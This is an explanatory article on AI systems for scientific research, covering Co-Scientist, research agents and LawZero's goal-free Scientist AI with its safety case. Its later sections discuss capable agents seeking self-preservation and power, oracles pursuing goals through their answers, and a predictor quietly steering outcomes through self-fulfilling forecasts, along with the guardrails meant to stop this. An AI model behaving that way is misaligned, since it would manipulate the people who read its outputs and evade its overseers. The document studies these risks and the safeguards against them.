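A scientist gives Google's Co-Scientist its research goal in ordinary language. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as a set of agents built on the Gemini language model. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise or combine them, and a ranking agent compares them in a tournament, partly by staging scientific debates.

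The tournament uses the Elo ratings used in chess. A hypothesis gains points when it wins a comparison, and more for beating a higher-rated opponent. In the usual chess formula, a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%. By default, the system looks for hypotheses that are plausible, novel, testable and safe, as judged by the language model. It does not calculate information gain at any step.

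Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system spent more time computing. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, its hypotheses eventually had higher ratings than both those from other language models and the "best guess" answers of the experts who set the goals. But these ratings came from the system's own tournament, and Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are not an independent measure of truth.

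Laboratory experiments provide better evidence. Cancer specialists chose five existing drugs from the system's 30 highest-ranked suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited the cancer cells. The specialists then selected three candidates with no earlier preclinical evidence of working against the disease. One of them, KIRA6, was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against a non-cancerous line, but it was less potent against two other leukaemia lines than against the non-cancerous cells. In another test, the system took two days to propose how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species. A research team had already discovered this mechanism but had not yet published it.

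These results show that the system can suggest ideas worth testing. They are weaker evidence about the ranking, because the drugs came from the top of the list and experts had already filtered them. Researchers would also have to test some lower-rated hypotheses to find out whether a higher rating means a better hypothesis.

### Whether experts find the results worthwhile

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery with four different rewards and asked people with advanced science degrees to judge the hypotheses it found. One reward was Bayesian surprise, and the other three were based on asking the language model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

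| Reward that guided the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise was far better at finding hypotheses that surprised people, but it made almost no difference to whether people found them interesting or useful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well. They may be right, since people gave the hypotheses from all four searches nearly the same high scores. Surprising hypotheses may also be no more useful than the rest. In either case, the ratings are not evidence that searching for surprises finds more worthwhile research.

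The expert ratings of Co-Scientist are also modest. Experts ranked its output against that of three other models on 11 goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Its average rank of 2.36 was the best of the four, but random ranking would give 2.5. The experts rated its novelty 3.64 out of 5 and its impact 3.09. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could complete a whole research project. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the characters that language models can play. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike what it was built for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use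 and additional computing power to answer each question. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The researchers had to fix one software fault, but the agents did the rest of the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They liked the literature reviews and a few minor findings, and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

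The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with those ideas. They tested them on small or artificial datasets, treated the failures as conclusive and moved on to something less ambitious. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for would work.

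Criticism didn't help much either. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the drafts and raised many of the objections the human experts later made, but it mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the work. Kirgis and colleagues think a good AI reviewer could speed up progress by supplying a training signal, but they couldn't tell whether theirs was good because it never reviewed a paper that deserved acceptance.

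A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. It used more realistic data but spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, so it had little left to test its best one properly.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. But the AI reviewer found many of the same faults, so bias is unlikely to explain the whole result. People chose the question in both projects, so neither tested the agents' judgement about which questions are worth asking.

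OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division of labour inside the company. OpenAI says it has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Between January and July, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

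High-level planning made up a very small share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. This share doesn't measure how well the agents plan, because a good plan can be short and researchers may prefer to make the decision themselves.

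## Whether a system can investigate without goals of its own

OpenAI's researchers decide what its automated intern works on, but the intern still works towards a goal. Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists who developed deep learning, wants to build a system with no goal of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They fear that a capable agent would have reasons to preserve itself and gain power whatever its goal was, and they think a machine could help with research, including the choice of experiments, without being an agent.

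### A machine that only predicts

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories, which are cause-and-effect explanations made of statements that can be true or false. It weights each theory by its simplicity and its fit to the data, much as AIXI weights programs. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.7 gives a heated vial a 0.9 chance of crystallising, and another with a weight of 0.3 gives it a 0.2 chance. The inference machine returns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Averaging over every possible theory would take too long, so a neural network would approximate the average.

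Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. By this definition, a classifier trained only to match observed frequencies has no goal, but one whose training gives double weight to mistakes about one class does. If 10% of vials are explosive, the first classifier learns to report a 10% chance that a vial is explosive. The second learns to report about 18%, because its training penalizes missing an explosive vial twice as much as raising a false alarm.

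Human writing is a harder problem because people write to persuade, please and deceive, and a system trained to continue their text may learn to do the same. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, proposes rewriting the training data so that each claim comes with its source. "The vial holds salt" becomes "the supplier's label said the vial holds salt", and the system has to infer whether it does. If many more people wrote online that the Earth is flat, a system trained this way would learn more about those people without necessarily coming to agree with them.

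They compare the ideal system to the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall no matter who is underneath. If Hume was right that reason alone can't produce motives, a system could know a great deal about causes and have no motives. That would make a predictor without goals possible in principle, but it doesn't show that a particular training method will produce one.

### How it would propose an experiment

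In the 2025 proposal, a separate neural network suggests experiments at random, but favours those expected to reveal more about which theory is true. Another copy of Scientist AI screens out dangerous or unethical suggestions. People then run or simulate the experiments, and the results are added to the data.

Another network learns to estimate each experiment's expected information gain from simulations:

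1. The program draws a candidate experiment, such as heating the vial.
2. It draws a theory from the world model.
3. It draws a result that this theory predicts.
4. It compares the probability the theory gave to that result with the average probability over all theories, and trains the estimator on the logarithm of the ratio.

If crystals had a probability of 0.8 under the theory and 0.5 on average, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.68 bits. Over many draws, these logarithms average out to the expected gain that a knowledge-seeking agent would calculate.

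A knowledge-seeking agent, however, gets utility only if the test takes place, while the network that suggests experiments gets its score from simulations. That score is the same whether the chemist heats the vial or ignores the suggestion, so the network's training gives it no reason to persuade her. This is the best argument that a system can report which experiment would be most informative without wanting anyone to run it.

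Fornasiere and colleagues make the stronger claim that the system has "no drive to resolve uncertainty" and no channel through which a user could instill one. If two theories fit the data equally well, they write, the system averages them. This is hard to reconcile with a design that includes a network trained to suggest informative tests. The two accounts are compatible only if "the system" excludes both that network and the people who use it.

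### What the safety case proves

Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero released a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Its argument covers only the Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that returns probabilities.

The proposal requires a Predictor's training to be "consequence-invariant", which means that training never rewards or selects a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Each training run uses a fixed dataset. Developers must not choose between saved versions by checking which version's forecasts came true after release, because a version could score well by making the world easier to predict. They can add later events to the dataset for a new training run.

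The designers also specify a harmful event. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of that event, compared with withholding it, and blocks the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, it raises the odds of harm beyond a limit the designers set. To do that, it would usually have to underestimate harm many times in a coordinated way.

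The main theorem is

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor})\le C\times R$$

Before training, the Predictor's settings are random. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among random ones with about the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

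The case depends on whether *R* and *C* are small. For *R*, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor supervising a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They call this number illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice the mistakes could have a common cause. A Predictor that wrongly classified flattery as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 turns, and if one Predictor in 1,000 made that error, *R* would be far larger.

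For *C*, they argue that training should not favor dangerous Predictors if consequences never affect the training signal. That is plausible, but neither quantity can be computed directly. Researchers could show that *R* is not small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that *R* is small.

The safety case is theoretical and includes proposed tests of its assumptions. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scales. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) stresses that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes Scientist AI as an architectural bet that growing capability can go into explanation instead of open-ended agency. That description seems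 to fit the current evidence.

### Tools, oracles and the pressure to let them act

The idea is older than LawZero. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that researchers worried about AI had neglected "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays a good route but lets the driver decide whether to follow it. A laboratory tool could similarly only list the best experiments and explain its choices.

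The same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined "oracles", AIs that act only by answering questions, in *Thinking Inside the Box*. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle with goals can pursue them through its answers, because people act on what it tells them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an oracle that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions and so might try to make the world more predictable. Much of the work on oracles looked for ways to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas LawZero hopes to train a system so that it never develops preferences that would require containment.

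*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the writer Gwern Branwen, replies to the case for tools partly on economic grounds. Suppose an experiment takes 10 minutes and a chemist takes another 20 to review it. She and her tool can complete 16 experiments in an eight-hour day, while a machine that works without review can complete 144 in 24 hours. On this argument, a laboratory that insists on review will lose to one that doesn't. Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own data, calculations and experiments learns more from the same resources.

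Gwern's economic argument is that people will build agents, and so far he has mostly been right. Several automated research systems already run their own code experiments, and LawZero itself says its current research is moving toward agentic extensions. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition favours agents, which is one reason they call for regulation as well as better designs. They answer the argument about learning with the network that suggests informative experiments, which should recover some of an agent's advantage while people keep control. How much human review slows research depends on the field, and the delay hardly matters when it adds 20 minutes to a six-week experiment.

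### One experiment, described in two ways

Suppose the chemist has a single vial that is equally likely to hold either of two compounds. Heating it would identify the compound for certain, a gain of 1 bit, but would use up the vial and carry a 1% risk of toxic fumes. Scanning it would identify the compound correctly 80% of the time, a gain of 0.28 bits, and do no damage. If the system suggests each experiment with a probability proportional to its information gain, it will suggest heating with a probability of 1/1.28, or about 0.78.

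| Step | As a predictor without goals | As part of an agent | Who supplies the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which compound is in the vial | The system receives a question | The question puts chemistry ahead of scratches on the bench | The chemist |
| Predict the results of each test | It reports probabilities | It reports probabilities | Nobody |
| Score the tests | It calculates 1 bit and 0.28 bits | It ranks tests by information and ignores the loss of the vial | The designers |
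| Suggest heating | It draws from a distribution | It favours the test with the higher score | The designers |
| Check for harm | It compares 1% with a limit of 2% | It treats a 1% risk of fumes as acceptable | The designers |
| Decide whether to heat | It has finished its work | It waits for permission to act | The chemist |
| Add the result and ask again | It receives new data and a new question | It completes a cycle that keeps reducing uncertainty | Whoever set up the cycle |

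Someone who thinks the system has no goals can accept every entry in the last column, because none of them names the Predictor. A critic can also accept the entries but reply that an investigation includes all seven steps. Choosing the question, the score and the acceptable risk already involves ranking some outcomes above others.

Suppose the laboratory replaces the chemist with a short program that asks the same question about each new vial, runs any suggestion that passes the check, and feeds back the result. The Predictor hasn't changed, but the laboratory as a whole now chooses actions for the information they bring, which makes it a knowledge-seeking agent with a safety limit. LawZero's researchers acknowledge this possibility. The 2025 proposal warns that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do, doing it, and reporting the result, and the safety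 case states that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. *AI Safety* (2026) plans for such a combination, in which an agentic program might propose a software patch while the Predictor forecasts its effects.

So part of the dispute is about where to draw the boundary of "the system". But it still matters where the ranking is. LawZero's approach has an advantage here because people can read the 2% limit in the assembled laboratory's code and change it, while an agent that learned everything through reward may have its ranking spread across billions of numerical settings, where it is hard to find.

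Repeating the cycle also creates risks that can't be seen by checking each step alone. If each of 100 experiments has an independent 1% chance of releasing fumes, every one passes the check, but the chance of at least one release is about 63%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable effect, and they leave the builders of a particular system to show that this won't happen. Having a person in the cycle, such as the chemist, helps only if she sometimes refuses, because approving whatever the system suggests adds delay without adding judgement.

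### The cost of error and the choice of questions

Philosophers of science had a similar argument about human scientists. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Showing that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison should take more evidence than showing that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

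If wrongly accepting a hypothesis would be as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the best policy is to accept it when its probability is above 0.5. If wrongly accepting it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. Both thresholds depend on a judgement about how bad each error would be, and Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. The same hypothesis may matter to many people with different things at stake, so no single threshold for accepting it could suit them all. A probability of 0.95 that a compound is stable may be high enough to store a gram of it behind a blast shield, but too low to post it to a school.

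The Predictor resembles the scientist Jeffrey described. It returns a probability, such as 0.95, and the guardrail or the user sets the threshold. Rudner had anticipated this defence and objected that anyone who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.95 is the right probability. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a further hypothesis about that confidence.

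Jeffrey's answer works for an ideal reasoner, but Rudner's argument applies more to a machine with limited data and computing power. Before training starts, someone has to decide which records to treat as facts. If the designers enter "the vial contained white crystals" as a direct measurement, they have accepted that the camera was working. They could enter "the camera reported white crystals" instead, but they have to stop adding qualifications at some point. Someone also has to decide when to stop training. The safety case requires training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, so the designers' concerns affect where the Predictor is most accurate.

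These choices don't bias the answers the way double-counting explosive vials does. With unlimited training, the Predictor would give the same answers however much weight each kind of question received, as long as every question received some. With limited training, it will make larger errors on subjects its designers thought unimportant. Rudner's argument therefore shows that building a Predictor requires value judgements, but the Predictor can still have no preferences about what happens.

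Philip Kitcher's argument about which questions to ask, in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), is that science aims at significant truths and that significance depends partly on what people care about. For example, a map of an underground railway leaves out most truths about a city because its users want to know where to change trains. Kitcher also argued that some inquiries may not be worth pursuing if their likely results would harm people who are already disadvantaged.

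Information gain doesn't measure significance in this sense, since reading a shelf label can yield more bits than identifying the compound. A laboratory could choose questions at random instead of ranking them, but it would then spend much of its time studying scratches and shelf labels, and it would still need a rule about dangerous experiments.

Fornasiere and colleagues, who defend Scientist AI, accept all of this and leave the choice of questions to people. They write that the interests of human life rightly shape science, and that this partiality is "a condition of responsibility". They want the machine to be a disinterested witness because nobody yet knows whether AI can handle such responsibility. So on their account, the machine does only part of what a scientist does.

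### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A predictor without preferences can still influence events if people read its predictions. Suppose the chemist asks for the probability that she will heat a certain vial today. She trusts the machine, so a forecast above 0.5 makes her 90% likely to heat it, and any other forecast makes her 10% likely. An accurate forecast *q* has to satisfy

$$q=P(\text{she heats the vial}\mid\text{the machine announces }q)$$

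Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 would both be accurate, so accuracy can't decide between them, but the choice largely determines what happens to the vial. If the chemist instead liked to prove the machine wrong, heating after low forecasts and cooling after high ones, no forecast would be accurate. Researchers use the term performative prediction for forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. This is a serious problem for a supposedly goalless system, because a hidden preference could determine which forecast it gives without making any forecast less accurate.

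One remedy, which Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke developed for oracles, is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. Suppose the chemist would then have a 0.5 probability of heating the vial. The machine answers 0.5 and gains nothing by distorting the answer, because the answer has no effect in the imagined world. But the answer may be useless to someone who does read it, for example if seeing it lowers the chemist's probability of heating the vial to 0.1. Bengio and colleagues add that if the imagined situation contradicts the training data, no probability is uniquely correct, so the machine could again give any answer.

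In later LawZero work, the Predictor answers conditional questions, such as how likely she is to heat the vial if the machine announces 0.1 or 0.2. A separate program then finds the consistent forecasts and chooses between them by a published rule, such as taking the one with the lower predicted risk of harm. If heating is the greater danger, it announces 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits least about the future, but 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from 0.5, so that rule may not help here. They also say that getting accurate answers to the conditional questions is still an open problem. The rule based on harm gives a clear answer, but it requires the designers to rank the outcomes.

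Consequence-invariant training is meant to stop the Predictor from making the choice itself. The safety case illustrates this with a counter that moves left or right along a number line. It moves right with whatever probability the Predictor announces, between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in that range comes true. A Predictor steering the counter towards +5 would announce 3/4 whenever the counter was below 5 and 1/4 whenever it was above. Consequence-invariance rules this out because it requires mirror-image forecasts for mirror-image futures. If the Predictor gives a move to the right a probability of 3/4 at −2, it has to give it 1/4 at +2, whereas steering towards +5 requires 3/4 at both.

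Bengio and colleagues point out that a Predictor pulling the counter towards 0 would still pass the test, since 0 is its own mirror image. They also note that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world contains, which they have not analysed.

The last resort is to withhold a forecast that would do harm, for example by swinging an election. The guardrail's calculations are based on the assumption that silence is the cautious option. But silence could be the most dangerous reply if the chemist asks whether the smoke she sees means the vial is about to explode. The safety case does not cover such situations, which are left for separate analysis.
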